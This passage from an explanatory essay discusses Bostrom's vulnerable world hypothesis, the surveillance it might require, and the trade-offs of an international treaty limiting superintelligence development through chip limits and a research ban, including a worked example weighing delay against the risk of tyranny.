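- Type-2a: a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do so, for example because whichever state strikes first would win a nuclear war.
- Type-2b: a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating, as with a much worse form of global warming.
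- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident.

Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require much stronger global governance, to stop states from endangering each other, and much stronger preventive policing, to stop individuals. In the extreme case, everyone might have to wear a device that constantly recorded what they did, and officials would use computers to monitor the recordings for signs of a forbidden experiment. He argues that such surveillance might be the only way to survive some technologies that would otherwise destroy civilisation, but he doesn't claim that the world is vulnerable in this way or that the surveillance would be a good idea on balance.

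The main objection is that people might never be able to remove a government with those powers. It could identify its opponents before they organised, and no foreign rival would be left to defeat it or offer a better example. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. People who fear it more than they fear future inventions may reasonably prefer to accept the risks of those inventions.

In the worked example about delay, waiting 30 years raised humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. Suppose the authority that enforced the wait had a small chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. If the chance was 0.1% a year, the total risk over 30 years would be about 3%, and the delay would still be worthwhile. At 1% a year, the total would be 26%, and the delay would do more harm than good. The break-even point is about 0.6% a year. Nobody can estimate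 that chance with much confidence, but the example shows why a long halt needs much better safeguards against abuse than a short one.

People who want to limit AI reply that they don't need anything like universal surveillance. A race between states to build superintelligence is closest to Type-2a, or to Type-0 if the builders don't see the danger. In either case, only a few governments and companies with enormous data centres need watching, and inspectors at those sites would have no reason to look into people's homes. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of some nuclear research, and democracies haven't become police states as a result.

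Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative to a treaty is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. They suggest limiting abuse of the treaty's powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. Mutual distrust between the United States and China would also help, since each would have a reason to expose the other's abuses.

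That distrust protects other countries less well. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide which AI the rest of the world could build, and might use force against a country that disobeyed. They would also benefit from the restrictions, so they could keep them after the danger had passed. A fixed end date, renewable only with the consent of many countries, would make this harder, but anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would then know how long to wait.

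The research ban is more worrying for civil liberties than the chip limits. Inspectors can count chips without learning what anybody thinks, but enforcing a research ban means questioning scientists and monitoring their work. Yet without some limit on research, better algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous models on ordinary computers. AI would then move from Type-2a to Type-1, and inspecting a few large data centres would no longer be enough.
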